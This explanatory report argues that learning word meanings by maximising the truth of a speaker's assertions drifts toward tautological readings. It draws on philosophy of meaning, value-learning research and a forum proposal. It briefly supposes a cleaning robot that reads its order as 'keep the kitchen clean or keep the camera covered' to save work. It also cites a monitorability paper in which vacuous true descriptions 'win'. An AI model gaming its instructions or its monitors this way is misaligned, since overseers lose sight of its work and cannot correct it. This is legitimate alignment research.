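# Why truth-maximising update rules favour tautological readings of human statements

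## What it means to score a reading by truth

A truth-maximising update rule is a method for learning what someone's sentences mean. The learner, usually a machine, starts with many guesses about meaning, checks each one against what the speaker has asserted, and shifts its confidence towards the guesses that make those assertions true. Researchers in AI alignment, who try to build AI systems that do what people want, are interested in such rules because a machine that could work out what people mean could also learn from what they say about their wishes and principles. However, the guesses that score best tend to be those that turn the speaker's assertions into statements that can't be false, so the learner might take "it is raining" to mean that 2+2=4. This happens because a claim that says less is less likely to be false, which philosophers of science have long recognised.

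### Learning values from what people say

*Value learning* means building an AI system that infers what people want or value from evidence, so that nobody has to specify it all in advance. The evidence may be behaviour, as when a machine watches an expert pick mushrooms and tries to infer which kinds the expert prizes. But behaviour usually fits several explanations, and people can convey their values more quickly by talking. *How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) presents a small formal model of this case. A mushroom's worth is the sum of the values of its visible features, and an expert can give either an instruction ("pick that one") or a description ("blue is worth −2"). A listener who takes descriptions literally rules out every hypothesis about the values that would make the description false, and keeps the rest. Only descriptions matter for what follows,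 since an instruction is neither true nor false.

Some robotics research uses the same idea. *QuickLAP* (2025) treats a user's words as uncertain evidence about a hidden reward function (a numerical measure of how good each outcome is for that user) and combines them with the user's physical corrections. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) uses verbal corrections to determine which features of a situation matter, and demonstrations to determine how much they matter. The evidence can also come from ordinary chat. In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) had a language model predict 20 people's answers to a standard values questionnaire from the messages each person had sent to a chatbot over a month. The predictions agreed moderately well with the people's own answers, though the model overestimated how much they valued self-direction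 and underestimated how much they valued tradition.

LaCroix (2022) makes a stronger claim for language, arguing in *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial* that robust alignment is impossible without it. LaCroix compares a machine and its user to a mechanic and a car owner. The mechanic acts for the owner, but their aims may differ, and problems arise largely because the mechanic has information that the owner lacks. Closing complicated information gaps requires a rich channel, and LaCroix considers language uniquely rich. The argument relies heavily on that uniqueness, which one can doubt while granting that what people say is very good evidence of what they value.

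All of this assumes that the machine interprets words correctly. Language models learn English in training, and Sumers and colleagues assume that speaker and listener share a lexicon, a table that fixes which states of the world each utterance is true of. They leave learning the table to later work. The assumption is harmless for "blue" but less obviously so for "fair" or "harm", and a designer might want a machine that can revise its interpretation of people's words based on what they say later. Such a machine needs a standard for comparing lexicons.

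### Why truth looks like a guide to meaning

Truth is the natural candidate. A traveller with no Italian who hears "piove" on several wet mornings, and never on a dry one, will guess that it has to do with rain. The guess rests on two assumptions: that people mostly say what they believe, and that about everyday matters they are mostly right. (A close relative of this pair goes by the name of charity in the philosophy of interpretation.)

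David Lewis made the connection between truth and meaning precise in 1975. On his account, quoted in *Lewis on languages and language* (2009), a population uses a language when it has a convention of truthfulness and trust in that language. People are truthful in a language if they try never to utter sentences that are untrue in it. They are trusting if they expect others to be truthful and so, as the course notes *Defining convention* put it, believe what others tell them. Lewis was asking what makes a given language the language of a given population. A learner can instead try to infer which language a population uses by comparing many candidates and preferring those in which the people's utterances are true. This method relies on the truthfulness part of the convention but not on trust.

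In *Prevalence of Lying*, Serota et al. (2010) asked 1,000 American adults how many lies they had told in the past 24 hours. Sixty per cent reported none, and 5% of respondents accounted for almost half of all the lies. Respondents may have lied about how often they lie, and the survey does not cover honest mistakes, which are another source of falsehood. Still, the results fit the assumption that people are truthful reasonably well. They also suggest that a learner would benefit from finding out early whether its speaker belongs to the 5%.

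### Propositions and readings

To compare meanings, we need a way to represent them. Philosophers and linguists often model a *proposition*, which is what a speaker asserts with a sentence, as the set of possible situations in which the assertion is true. The proposition that it is raining is the set of all situations in which it is raining. It is true today if today's situation belongs to that set.

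A *reading* is a hypothesis about what a speaker's sentences mean, and it assigns a proposition to each sentence. One reading might pair "it is raining" with rainy situations and another with snowy ones. A reading need not be sensible or respect how sentences are put together. According to LaCroix, a defining feature of human language is that the meaning of a complex expression depends on the meanings of its parts and their arrangement. A reading that followed this principle and took "not" to express negation would have to assign "it is not raining" exactly the situations it withheld from "it is raining". But the definition allows a reading to assign the two sentences any propositions, including the same one.

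One proposition is *weaker* than another if it is true in every situation where the other is true, and in some others too. If we treat propositions as sets of situations, the weaker one properly contains the stronger. "It is raining or snowing" is weaker than "it is raining", and "it is raining hard" is *stronger*. Many pairs, such as "it is raining" and "it is cold", overlap without either containing the other, so neither is weaker. The weakest proposition is the set of all situations, and a *tautological reading* assigns that set to every sentence.

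### Tautologies, necessary truths and near-certain truths

This report uses "tautological" more loosely than logicians do. In logic, a tautology is true because of its form alone. "It is raining or it is not raining" stays true if any other sentence replaces "it is raining" throughout. A *necessary truth* need only be true in every possible situation, and it may not stay true when its words are replaced. *Logical Truth* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2006) gives an example adapted from the medieval logician Albert of Saxony: "If a widow runs, then a female runs." This is true in every possible situation, but replacing "female" with "log" produces a sentence of the same form that is not true. So on most views the original sentence is necessary without being a truth of logic.

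Most people would say that 2+2=4 is not strictly a tautology, since replacing 4 with 5 makes it false, though Bertrand Russell, who held that mathematics is logic, would have disagreed. The dispute makes no difference to a theory that identifies propositions with sets of situations. Two claims that are true in the same situations are necessarily equivalent, in the terminology of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hyperintensionality* (2021), and the theory treats them as the same proposition. It therefore cannot distinguish 2+2=4 from "it is raining or it is not raining". This is crude as an account of meaning, since a child who learns the sum has surely learned something other than a fact about the weather. But it does no harm when scoring by truth, because the score depends only on where a proposition is true, so a reading on which every sentence means 2+2=4 counts as tautological.

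*Near-certain truths*, unlike tautologies, are contingent, meaning that they could have been false, but in practice they never are. "People watch TV" is reliably true now but was false in antiquity. "Something exists" is even more certain. If there might have been nothing at all, it too is contingent, because it rules out that possibility. (Textbook logic makes it a logical truth, but only by stipulating that there is always at least one thing to talk about.) A reading on which every sentence means "something exists" is therefore not strictly tautological. It has some content, but no learner could observe it to be false, since the learner would have to exist to do so.

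### The weather example

This report uses a single example from here on. It rains on 30% of days. Each day a speaker reports either "it is raining" or "it is not raining", and is wrong 5% of the time on rainy and dry days alike. The errors are honest mistakes, perhaps from glancing through a dirty window. A typical run of 100 reports looks like this:

| | Rainy days | Dry days | All days |
|---|---|---|---|
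| "It is raining" | 28.5 | 3.5 | 32 |
| "It is not raining" | 1.5 | 66.5 | 68 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

Of the 100 reports, 95 are correct, 28.5 of them reporting rain and 66.5 reporting dry weather. False reports of rain outnumber false reports of dry weather only because they are made on dry days, which are more common than rainy ones.

Now suppose the learner does not know what "it is raining" means and considers five possible propositions, from strongest to weakest. The percentages show the share of days on which each is true. The whole example is invented, including the percentages for hard rain and overcast skies.

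1. It is raining hard (10%).
2. It is raining (30%).
3. It is raining or the sky is overcast (60%).
4. Something exists (every day, for practical purposes).
5. 2+2=4 (every day, and in every possible situation).

Each proposition is weaker than the one above it. Each is only part of a reading, which must also assign a proposition to "it is not raining". The intended reading assigns that sentence a proposition true on exactly the dry days, whereas the tautological reading assigns 2+2=4 to both sentences, so they mean the same thing even though they sound contradictory.

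### Credences, likelihoods and bits

A learner rarely knows the facts for certain, so it needs probabilities. Its *credence* in a proposition is the probability it assigns to the proposition being true. When it knows only the climate, its credence in rain today is 0.30, and this starting value is the *prior*. It then receives evidence, such as the speaker's report "it is raining". The *likelihood* of a hypothesis is the probability of that evidence if the hypothesis is true. The speaker makes this report with probability 0.95 if it is raining and 0.05 if it is dry. *Language and Experience* (2025), which models how people learn from advice, treats the likelihood of a theory, given a message, as the probability that a speaker who believed the theory would have produced the message.

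The *posterior* is the credence that results when the learner takes the evidence into account. The usual rule, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* calls conditionalization, sets the new credence in a hypothesis equal to the old credence in it conditional on the evidence. Here that comes to

P(rain | report of rain) = (0.95 × 0.30) / 0.32 ≈ 0.89.

The table gives the same answer, since 28.5 of the 32 reports of rain fall on rainy days. Reports of dry weather are more reliable, since 66.5 out of 68, or about 98%, are right.

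Expressing a probability *p* in *bits*, as −log₂ *p*, is often convenient because bits add when probabilities multiply. Less probable events have more bits. A certainty has 0 bits, dry weather at 70% has about 0.51, heads on a fair coin has 1, and rain at 30% has about 1.74.

### The hard and the soft truth score

Let the speaker make *n* assertions, *s*₁ to *s*ₙ, in situations *w*₁ to *w*ₙ, and let *r* be a reading, so that *r*(*s*ᵢ) is the proposition it assigns to the *i*-th assertion. If the learner has a reliable record of the facts, it can count. Put *t*ᵢ = 1 if *w*ᵢ belongs to *r*(*s*ᵢ), and *t*ᵢ = 0 if it does not. The *hard truth score* is the share of assertions that the reading makes true:

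Hard(*r*) = (*t*₁ + *t*₂ + … + *t*ₙ) / *n*.

In the weather example, the intended reading scores 95/100. A reading that swaps the meanings of the two sentences, so that "it is raining" means that it is dry and vice versa, scores 5/100. The rule therefore favours the intended reading over this kind of rival, as one would hope.

If the learner has no such record, it must fall back on its credences. Let *c*ᵢ be its credence that *r*(*s*ᵢ) is true in the *i*-th situation. The *soft truth score* is the product:

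Soft(*r*) = *c*₁ × *c*₂ × … × *c*ₙ.

Suppose the learner is indoors, listening for drops on the roof. The speaker reports rain on three days, and from the sound alone the learner's credences in rain on those days are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8. The intended reading scores 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.648, or about 0.63 bits. The swapped reading scores 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.002, or about 9 bits. A lower score in bits is better. The credences must come from evidence other than the speaker's report, here the sound on the roof, because a learner that took the report as proof of rain would already have settled what it meant.

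The two scores differ in how they combine assertions, as well as in whether the learner knows the facts. The hard score is an average, so one false assertion among many lowers it only slightly, whereas the soft score is a product, so a single assertion with credence 0 reduces it to 0. Averaging the credences instead would give the hard score that the learner should expect, which is about 0.87 for the three reports of rain on the intended reading. The product is the probability that all the assertions are true only if they are independent, and the weather on successive days generally isn't.

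A *truth-maximising rule* is any learning rule that ranks readings by one of these scores. The simplest picks the highest-scoring reading. A more cautious version multiplies each reading's prior by its soft score, then rescales the results so that they sum to 1. With equal priors on the intended and the swapped reading, the three reports give the intended reading a probability of 0.648/0.650, or 99.7%. This calculation has the same form as conditionalization, but it replaces the likelihood, which is the probability that the speaker would say what they said, with the soft score, which is the probability that what they said is true.

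## Why the always-true reading gets the highest score

On the tautological reading every assertion is certain to be true, whatever the speaker said and whatever the weather was, so both truth scores are 1. The argument that a truth-maximising rule will favour this reading has three premises:

1. A reading's score depends only on whether the propositions it assigns to the speaker's assertions are true, or on how probable they are.
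2. The tautological reading is among the candidates.
3. Nothing else in the rule counts against it.

Under a truth-maximising update rule, no reading can score higher than the tautological one. Any reading that makes the speaker's statement false, or makes it something the learner doubts, scores lower.

Premise 1 restates what a truth-maximising rule is. Philosophers have defended such a rule as an account of what meaning is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Meaning* describes a view on which, with some qualifications, the right assignment of meanings to a speaker's sentences is the one that maximises the truth of what the speaker utters. Premise 2 holds because a reading can assign any proposition to any sentence. Premise 3 holds for the simplest rule, which picks the highest-scoring reading, and for the cautious version when the priors are equal. Under most repairs,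 premise 2 or 3 no longer holds.

### Weakening never lowers the score

The tautological reading is the extreme case of something more general. Take any reading *r*, and let *r*\* assign each sentence either the same proposition as *r* or a weaker one. As sets of situations, *r*(*s*) lies inside *r*\*(*s*) for every sentence *s*. If the *i*-th assertion is true on *r*, then the situation *w*ᵢ belongs to *r*(*s*ᵢ), so it also belongs to the larger set *r*\*(*s*ᵢ), and the assertion is true on *r*\* too. Weakening can turn false assertions into true ones but never the reverse, and therefore

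Hard(*r*\*) ≥ Hard(*r*).

The soft score behaves in the same way. A set is at least as probable as any set it contains, so each credence on *r*\* is at least as high as the matching credence on *r*, and the product of the credences is therefore at least as high too. Since the set of all situations contains every other set, one can weaken any reading step by step until it is tautological without ever lowering the score.

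The weather example shows how the score rises toward the always-true reading. The table varies only the meaning of "it is raining" and keeps "it is not raining" at its intended meaning. The assumption is that the speaker makes mistakes no more often in light rain than in heavy rain, or under grey skies than under blue.

| "It is raining" means | True reports of rain (of 32) | True reports in all (of 100) |
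|---|---|---|
| It is raining hard | 9.5 | 76 |
| It is raining | 28.5 | 95 |
| It is raining or overcast | 30 | 96.5 |
| Something exists | 32 | 98.5 |
| 2+2=4 | 32 | 98.5 |

The missing 1.5 points come from false reports of dry weather, which count as true once "it is not raining" means 2+2=4 as well. Here, a meaning that is too strong lowers the score by 19 points, while one that is slightly too weak raises it by 1.5. Maximising truth therefore discourages reading too much into people's words but does nothing to prevent reading too little into them.

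The same problem occurs in research on monitoring AI systems. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) considers English descriptions of a language model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. Anything a true description entails is also true, so the true descriptions always include empty ones such as "the model is processing text". Denamganaï concludes that a game can be "won by saying nothing" if it rewards any true description.

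*Lewis on conventions and meaning* (Speaks 2008) raises a related difficulty for the view that a sentence means whatever proposition a convention of truthfulness and trust attaches to it. Suppose nobody can believe *p* without also believing *q*, as perhaps nobody can believe that it is raining hard without believing that it is raining. If people utter a sentence only when they believe *p*, they utter it only when they believe *q*, and hearers who come to believe *p* on hearing it come to believe *q* as well. So the regularities that were supposed to give the sentence the meaning *p* hold equally for *q*, at least if speakers know how their utterances and beliefs are related, and Speaks thinks they might well know this. A learner who checked for trust in this sense as well as truthfulness would therefore be no better able to rule out weaker meanings.

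### Faultless speakers and fallible ones

If the speaker never errs or lies, the intended reading scores 100 out of 100, and so do the tautological reading and every reading in between. A learner that knows the weather for certain and multiplies its priors by these scores will therefore keep its original odds between the readings, however many reports it receives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions such ties as a standard worry about truth-maximisation, since many interpretations of a language seem likely to do equally well.

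*Meaning Without Use* (Lewis, 1992) gives examples that do not involve tautologies. In a population of devout theists, "Max likes cookies" might mean that Max likes cookies or that God knows that Max likes cookies. The theists think it very unlikely that one could be true without the other, so they are about equally truthful on both interpretations. Lewis also notes that a sentence nobody utters is never uttered falsely, whatever it means, and almost all English sentences are too long for anyone to utter. And if everybody already knows that a sentence is true, no pattern in its truthful use can reveal what it means. Lewis proposes working out the meaning of such a sentence from the grammar of the rest of the language. That is sensible for the occasional truism, but on the tautological reading every sentence is a truism, so no other part of the language is left to work from.

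The intended reading and the tautological reading tie only if the speaker is never wrong. A single mistake puts the tautological reading ahead. If the speaker is wrong 5% of the time, the intended reading scores 95 and the tautological reading scores 100. The gap equals the share of assertions that are false, whether they are lies or honest mistakes.

More data corrects some errors in choosing a reading. The reading that swaps rain and dry weather scores only 5, and the speaker makes too few mistakes for it to win. But a mistake lowers the score only of readings that make the report false, and the tautological reading makes every report true. More reports therefore leave its five-point lead over the correct reading unchanged and make that lead less likely to be due to chance.

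### How quickly a head start disappears

Under the soft rule, the learner's own doubts lower the intended reading's score even when the speaker is always right. For the learner listening to the roof, the intended reading scored 0.648 on three reports of rain, and it would score that even if all three were correct. The tautological reading scores 1, so with equal priors the odds after only three reports are about 1.5 to 1 in its favour.

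A designer might reply that the priors should not be equal, since nobody seriously thinks that people spend their days reciting arithmetic. It is worth seeing how much a strong prior achieves. Let *g* be the geometric mean of the credences over *n* statements, that is, the *n*-th root of their product. It is the right average to use because the soft score is then exactly *g*ⁿ. If *g* = 0.9, each statement costs the intended reading

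−log₂ 0.9 ≈ 0.152 bits,

while the tautological reading loses nothing. Now give the intended reading a head start of 100 bits, which means making it 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, times as probable as its rival at the outset. After *n* statements its lead is

100 − 0.152*n* bits,

which reaches zero at *n* = 100/0.152 ≈ 657.9. The intended reading is still ahead, barely, after 657 statements, and behind after 658. After 800 the odds against it exceed three million to one. With one weather report a day the crossing comes in less than two years.

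A larger head start only postpones this. Doubling it to 200 bits doubles the number of statements to 1,316, because the head start is fixed while the losses grow with each statement. Raising the average credence to 0.99 reduces the loss to 0.0145 bits per statement, so a 100-bit head start lasts for 6,896 statements. A learner whose only evidence is the climate has a credence of 0.3 in each report of rain and 0.7 in each report of dry weather. It loses about 0.9 bits per report on average and uses up the 100 bits in 111 reports.

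Better evidence helps the learner if the speaker never makes mistakes, but it can backfire if the speaker is fallible. Suppose the learner watches the sky closely enough to have a credence of 0.999 in every correct report and 0.001 in every mistaken one. Each mistake then lowers the literal reading's score by about 10 bits. At five mistakes per hundred reports, the literal reading loses its head start after about 200 reports, much sooner than it does for the learner who was only ever 90% sure.

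Scores of this form also appear in published research. In *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2022) study how one might translate sperm whale calls without any parallel texts. Their method uses a language model to estimate how plausible each text is, and picks the translator whose outputs are jointly most plausible. This score is also a product of probabilities, but each is the probability of encountering a text, not of the text being true. In their main analysis, a translator may never give two calls the same translation. In an extension, they drop that requirement and add a separate penalty for lost information. As the weight on that penalty approaches zero, the best translator turns every call into the single most plausible text, so everything the whales say might come out as "Hello". Their method avoids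 this outcome because its rule includes an extra term, which amounts to denying premise 3.

### Banning tautologies

Removing tautological readings from the list of candidates does not solve the problem, because the learner then moves to the closest remaining reading, such as "something exists", which is not a necessary truth but scores just as well.

A wider ban might exclude every proposition in which the learner's credence is above 0.99. If enough propositions have a credence of exactly 0.99, the best remaining readings assign those and lose 0.0145 bits per statement. The intended reading loses 0.152 bits, so its lead shrinks by about 0.1375 bits per statement, and its head start of 100 bits lasts for 727 statements instead of 657. Such a ban mainly moves the learner to readings at the limit. To do better, the designer would have to set the limit near the credence that the true meanings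 deserve, which differs from sentence to sentence and is part of what the learner was meant to find out.

It is also easy to build propositions that mention rain and are almost certain to be true. "It is raining or there has been no earthquake here today" is contingent and partly about the weather, but it is false only when it is dry and there has been an earthquake. Joining any proposition with "or" to something nearly certain makes the result nearly certain too.

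The padding that is most awkward for a ban on weak propositions uses the speaker's own fallibility. It reads "it is raining" as "it is raining or the speaker is mistaken about whether it is", and pads "it is not raining" in the same way. If the speaker reports rain, the first half is true on a rainy day and the second half on a dry day. With both statements padded, all 100 reports come out true. Yet the padded version of "it is raining" is far from a tautology. It is true on the 30 rainy days and on the 3.5 dry days when the speaker gets it wrong, or 33.5% of the time, against 30% for rain itself. No ban on weak propositions could exclude it without also excluding a great many ordinary meanings. This reading would do little harm in predicting the weather, but a learner who adopts it can never conclude that the speaker said something false, which matters a good deal if the speaker is talking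 about what is fair.

The soft rule gives this padding less of an advantage, because the learner has to set its credences without using the report. With a 5% chance of a mistake, a credence of 0.9 in rain becomes 0.905 in the padded proposition, and the score for the three days on which the learner listened to the roof rises only from 0.648 to 0.663. But the earthquake version scores very nearly 1.

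### Requiring different sentences to mean different things

A designer might try to rule out the tautological reading by requiring every sentence to have a different meaning, but the learner could still assign meanings that are always or almost certainly true. If it stores meanings as formulas, then 1+1=2, 2+2=4 and 3+3=6 are different meanings, and there are enough sums for every sentence anyone will utter. If it stores them as sets of situations, these sums all express the same proposition, so only one sentence could have it as its meaning. The learner could then give the other sentences meanings that are contingent but nearly certain, such as that there are more than five grains of sand on Earth, or more than six. These are different propositions because only the first would be true in a world with exactly six grains, and there are enough propositions of this kind for every sentence a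 speaker could say.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a distinctness requirement can work, so it is worth asking what they assume that fails here. In one of their two models, chance marks a share α of all texts as nonsense, which neither whales nor English speakers would produce. The correct translator is one of the candidates, every candidate is one-to-one, and there are not too many of them. Up to a constant factor, the share of texts that the chosen translator gets wrong is then at most

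log |Θ| / (α × min(*m*, |*T*|)),

where |Θ| is the number of candidate translators, *m* the number of texts the learner has seen and |*T*| the number of texts in the source language. The logarithm of |Θ| is the length of the description needed to single out one translator, so the result favours families of simple translators. The reason it holds is that nonsense lies scattered at random, and a translator that gets many texts wrong will sooner or later produce some. Their simulation of this model used 100,000 one-to-one translators drawn at random, none of them built to steer clear of nonsense.

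They illustrate the idea with a translator that renders "reef" as "ocean basin". One such error might go unnoticed, but later sentences put sea turtles in the same place, and a language model assigns a low probability to turtles at the bottom of an ocean basin. The translator then needs a second error to stay consistent with the first, and eventually it is caught in what they call a "web of deceit".

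Truths of arithmetic break this assumption. They form a large, easily described region that contains no falsehoods. A reading that uses only these truths never needs a second error to cover the first, because 3+3=6 is compatible with everything else the speaker could be taken to say. The two scores also measure different things. The plausibilities of different texts must add up to 1, so a translator that must produce many different texts cannot make all of them highly plausible, whereas a learner can be certain of any number of different propositions at once.

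### Preferring simple readings

Learning algorithms often favour simple hypotheses, for instance by halving a hypothesis's prior for each extra bit needed to state it. This makes the problem worse, because "every sentence means 2+2=4" fully specifies a reading, while the intended reading of English needs a dictionary and a grammar. Even at ten bits for each of 10,000 words, the dictionary alone takes 100,000 bits, which lowers the intended reading's prior by a factor of 2^100,000.

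Simplicity does help against rivals built by modifying the correct reading. Such a rival always takes longer to state because it contains the correct reading, as "raining or no earthquake" contains "raining". Philosophers have made a similar point about reference. Hilary Putnam argued that very many assignments of objects to words would make all our sentences true, and David Lewis answered that the correct assignment must also, as far as possible, pick out natural categories rather than gerrymandered ones. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, charity combined with this "eligibility" constraint is arguably the most widely held view of what fixes meaning.

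Williams (2007), in *Eligibility and Inscrutability*, accepts that the constraint rules out interpretations derived from the correct one, such as one on which "London" refers to Sydney, with compensating changes elsewhere. But other interpretations don't depend on the correct one. A theorem of the logician Leon Henkin guarantees that any consistent set of sentences (in standard first-order logic) has an interpretation that makes them all true, and the objects in it can be anything, including numbers. Williams's toy case has two sentences, "something is a dog" and "something is not a dog". Suppose the only objects are 0 and 1, and "dog" applies only to 0. Both sentences are then true, though neither is about dogs. The same method works for all the platitudes that people consider too obvious to question, provided that they are consistent and do not require infinitely many things to exist.

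On Lewis's approach, an interpretation is simpler when its definitions in terms of fundamental physics are shorter. The arithmetical interpretation has finitely many objects, so one can specify it with a list. The list is enormous, but its length doesn't depend on what matter is made of. The length of the intended interpretation does depend on this, because "human" and "table" must be defined in terms of the smallest constituents of things. Williams imagines worlds just like ours down to the quarks but with further layers of particles underneath. Each layer lengthens the intended interpretation's definitions, and at some depth the arithmetical interpretation becomes simpler. Williams calls such worlds Pythagorean and sees no reason to be confident that ours isn't one.

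Williams acknowledges that philosophers who accept larger-scale natural properties can resist the argument, because it assumes that only microphysical properties are fundamental. Drobňák (2021), in *Lewisian Naturalness and a new Sceptical Challenge*, disputes it by re-examining the conditions under which Lewis's criterion applies. An engineer can avoid the argument more easily by letting the learner's own vocabulary define what counts as simple and including "rain" and "dog" in it. This answers Williams but does not solve the original problem, because a constant assignment is still shorter than a dictionary in any vocabulary that can express a single truth.

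Imposing all three repairs together does not help either. A learner could number the speaker's sentences alphabetically and take the *n*-th to mean that there are more than *n* grains of sand on Earth. No sentence would be tautological, no two would have the same meaning, and the whole reading could be stated in one line. But this reading ignores the words in the sentences, including "not". If the learner had to treat "not" as negation, a requirement from the philosophy of interpretation, it could not read both "it is raining" and "it is not raining" as almost certainly true. Another solution is to give up premise 1 and use likelihood-based scoring, which measures how likely the speaker was to say the sentence.

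### A learner with nothing to gain

This failure is different from a more familiar one, in which an agent interprets its orders to suit itself. For example, a cleaning robot might take the order "keep the kitchen clean" to mean "keep the kitchen clean or keep the camera covered", because covering the camera is less work. The outcomes of the two failures look similar because weakening an order never makes it harder to satisfy. If the robot took its order to be "see to it that 2+2=4", it would not have to do any work.

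The causes are different, however. The robot misreads the order because the result affects its reward, and if cleaning reduced that reward no more than idling did, it would have no reason to misread. The weather learner has no orders to carry out and gains nothing from any reading. It would still arrive at 2+2=4 if it were interpreting a dead person's diary. A designer can remove the robot's motive by having a separate system, with no share in the reward, interpret the orders. But if that system learns meanings by maximising truth, it will still end up with readings that don't require the robot to do anything.

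## A rule that trusts speakers about what they mean

The rules considered so far compare what people say with the facts. In February 2021, a short proposal on an online forum for alignment researchers instead used the speaker's own account of what they mean. If someone says "by 'warm' I mean above 20 degrees", a good reading of their sentences should make that remark true, and making their weather reports true matters much less. A commenter objected that "it's raining" could come to mean 2+2=4. The author's replies are worth testing because they try to show that this kind of learner can avoid the tautological reading.

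### Learning from imperfect teachers

The proposal builds on Abram Demski's *Learning Normativity* (2020), a research agenda on how a machine could learn norms, which are roughly what people convey with the word "should". Demski's main example is language. Children learn to speak correctly even though nobody, including linguists, can give them a complete set of rules, and the speech they hear contains plenty of mistakes. They learn to treat some of what they hear as mistaken, whereas a system trained purely to imitate would reproduce the mistakes.

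A machine that learns norms would face the same difficulty, because labels, rules and demonstrations can all be wrong. Trainers could partly remedy this by expressing doubt, for instance by labelling a picture as 90% likely to be a cat. Demski wants more, because the learner may also have to revise its view of what the feedback meant. People who call something "weird" often mean that it is unusual but sometimes mean that it is bad, and people who say they don't understand a suggestion may mean that they don't endorse it. A learner should therefore consider several interpretations of its feedback. But then it has no fixed measure of error to train on, because what counts as an error depends on the interpretation. Demski sketches a model in which systems repeatedly select other systems, but thinks its most significant problem is that it can't reinterpret feedback.

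In a follow-up, *Recursive Quantilizers II* (2020), Demski divides the aim into two requirements. The learner should be able to reinterpret feedback completely, using a rich model of what people mean, and people should always be able to correct a learner that has gone wrong. These requirements are in tension because a system with an arbitrary model of what feedback means "can ignore anything". The tautological reading is an extreme case, in which the learner agrees with everything people say and learns nothing from it.

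### How the rule works

The proposal describes an interpreter that has an internal language for its own beliefs and a separate way of forming beliefs about the world. Its internal sentences need no interpretation, but the strings it receives from the speaker do, so it considers many possible readings of them. Each reading gives every string a probability of expressing one proposition or another, and some probability of meaning nothing.

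1. It gives every reading a prior probability.
2. For each sentence, it averages what the readings say the sentence means, weighting each reading by its prior. Call this average the *pool*.
3. It takes one reading and one sentence. It uses the reading to interpret that sentence and the pool to interpret all the others, and works out the probability that whatever the speaker says about their own meaning is then correct.
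4. It does this for every sentence and multiplies the results, which gives the reading's score.
5. It multiplies each prior by the score and rescales the products so that they sum to 1.
6. It treats the new probabilities as priors and returns to step 2, indefinitely.

A false report of rain does no harm by itself under this rule, since only statements about meaning count. A reading can gain if it gives one of those statements a meaning that favours it, but when the learner tests how the reading interprets any other sentence, it takes that statement's meaning from the pool. The repetition in step 6 is unusual. Conditionalization uses each piece of evidence once, whereas this learner reuses the same sentences in every round, on the grounds that its view of what they mean has changed.

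The rule assumes that speakers have authority over what they mean, which is disputable. Schlangen's *Norm Participation Grounds Language* argues that language rests on public standards for doing things right, and that authority lies with these standards. On that view, someone who sincerely insists that "mauve" is a shade of green is wrong. The proposal can accommodate some of this, because a speaker may say "I mean whatever people normally mean by it". A further suggestion is to treat "meaning" itself as a placeholder, to be filled in by whichever theory of meaning best satisfies the criteria that speakers have given. If those criteria favour public standards, the learner should end up deferring to those standards.

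The same device is supposed to help when the learner changes its concepts. Demski's example is a system that decides the distinction between fruit and vegetables is not useful, but should still keep the information in labels that used it. The proposal's author replies that speakers often leave exactly what their words refer to for later inquiry to settle, and that a learner can make statements about a new theory before adopting its vocabulary. This feature is attractive, but it depends on the learner having understood the speaker's instructions for applying old words to new concepts.

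### Two readings of two sentences

The proposal's example has only two sentences and two readings, A and B, with equal priors.

| | First sentence | Second sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Reading A | "It is cold" (90%), nothing (10%) | "When I describe a local state, it always obtains" (80%), nothing (20%) |
| Reading B | "It is raining" (90%), nothing (10%) | "When I describe a local state, it obtains with 60% probability" (80%), nothing (20%) |

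The interpreter has credence 0.1 that it is cold and 0.3 that it is raining. In the pool, the first sentence has probability 0.45 of meaning "it is cold", 0.45 of meaning "it is raining" and 0.1 of meaning nothing. The second has probability 0.4 of being a claim to be always right, 0.4 of being a claim to be right 60% of the time and 0.2 of being meaningless.

Start with A's interpretation of the first sentence. If the sentence means nothing, it can't conflict with anything. If it means that it is cold, the result depends on the second sentence. There is no conflict if that one means nothing. If the speaker claims to be always right, the claim holds only if it really is cold, which has probability 0.1. If the speaker claims to be right 60% of the time, the example counts 0.6 for a true description and 0.4 for a false one, which gives 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.42. Altogether this comes to

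0.1 + 0.9 × (0.2 + 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.42) = 0.4672.

For the second sentence, A's interpretation meets the pooled interpretation of the first. The claim to be always right holds if the first sentence means nothing (probability 0.1), if it means that it is cold and it really is (0.045), or if it means that it is raining and it really is (0.135). These add up to 0.28, so the result is

0.2 + 0.8 × 0.28 = 0.424.

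The product, 0.198, is A's score. The same steps give B a score of 0.5536 × 0.5968 = 0.330. After one round, A has a probability of 37.5% and B has 62.5%. After two rounds, the probabilities are 28% and 72%, and with further rounds B approaches certainty. B scores higher partly because rain is more likely than cold, and partly because B's speaker makes a more modest claim, which fits better with descriptions that are probably false.

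Becoming certain after two sentences seems reckless, but according to the paper, the calculation treats these two sentences as everything the speaker will ever say. A learner that expects to hear more should run the whole process for each possible future and average the results, weighted by probability. This answers the complaint in principle, but it takes an enormous amount of computation.

### The objection and the replies

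The commenter asked what connects the spoken sentence "it's raining" to the interpreter's belief about rain, and why the sentence couldn't mean 2+2=4 instead. The update rule seems to favour any reading that pairs the speaker's sentences with propositions that are always true. That would make the tautological reading an *attractor*, a state towards which repeated updating leads. The author first answered that the outcome depends on the prior, and that a learner whose prior is too far off will end up with nonsense. When the commenter persisted, the author gave two more replies.

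The rule favours readings that make the speaker right about what their statements mean. Those readings don't necessarily make the statements true, though in the example they do, because the speaker claims to say true things.

The second reply answers the objection that a reading on which the speaker never talks about meaning should beat every reading that finds such statements, because it can never make one false. The author concedes that it would if the learner rated each reading by itself, but the learner uses the pool. If most of the prior belongs to readings that are mostly correct, those readings determine what the speaker's remarks about meaning are, and a reading that ignores the remarks must still fit them.

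### Adding an empty reading to the example

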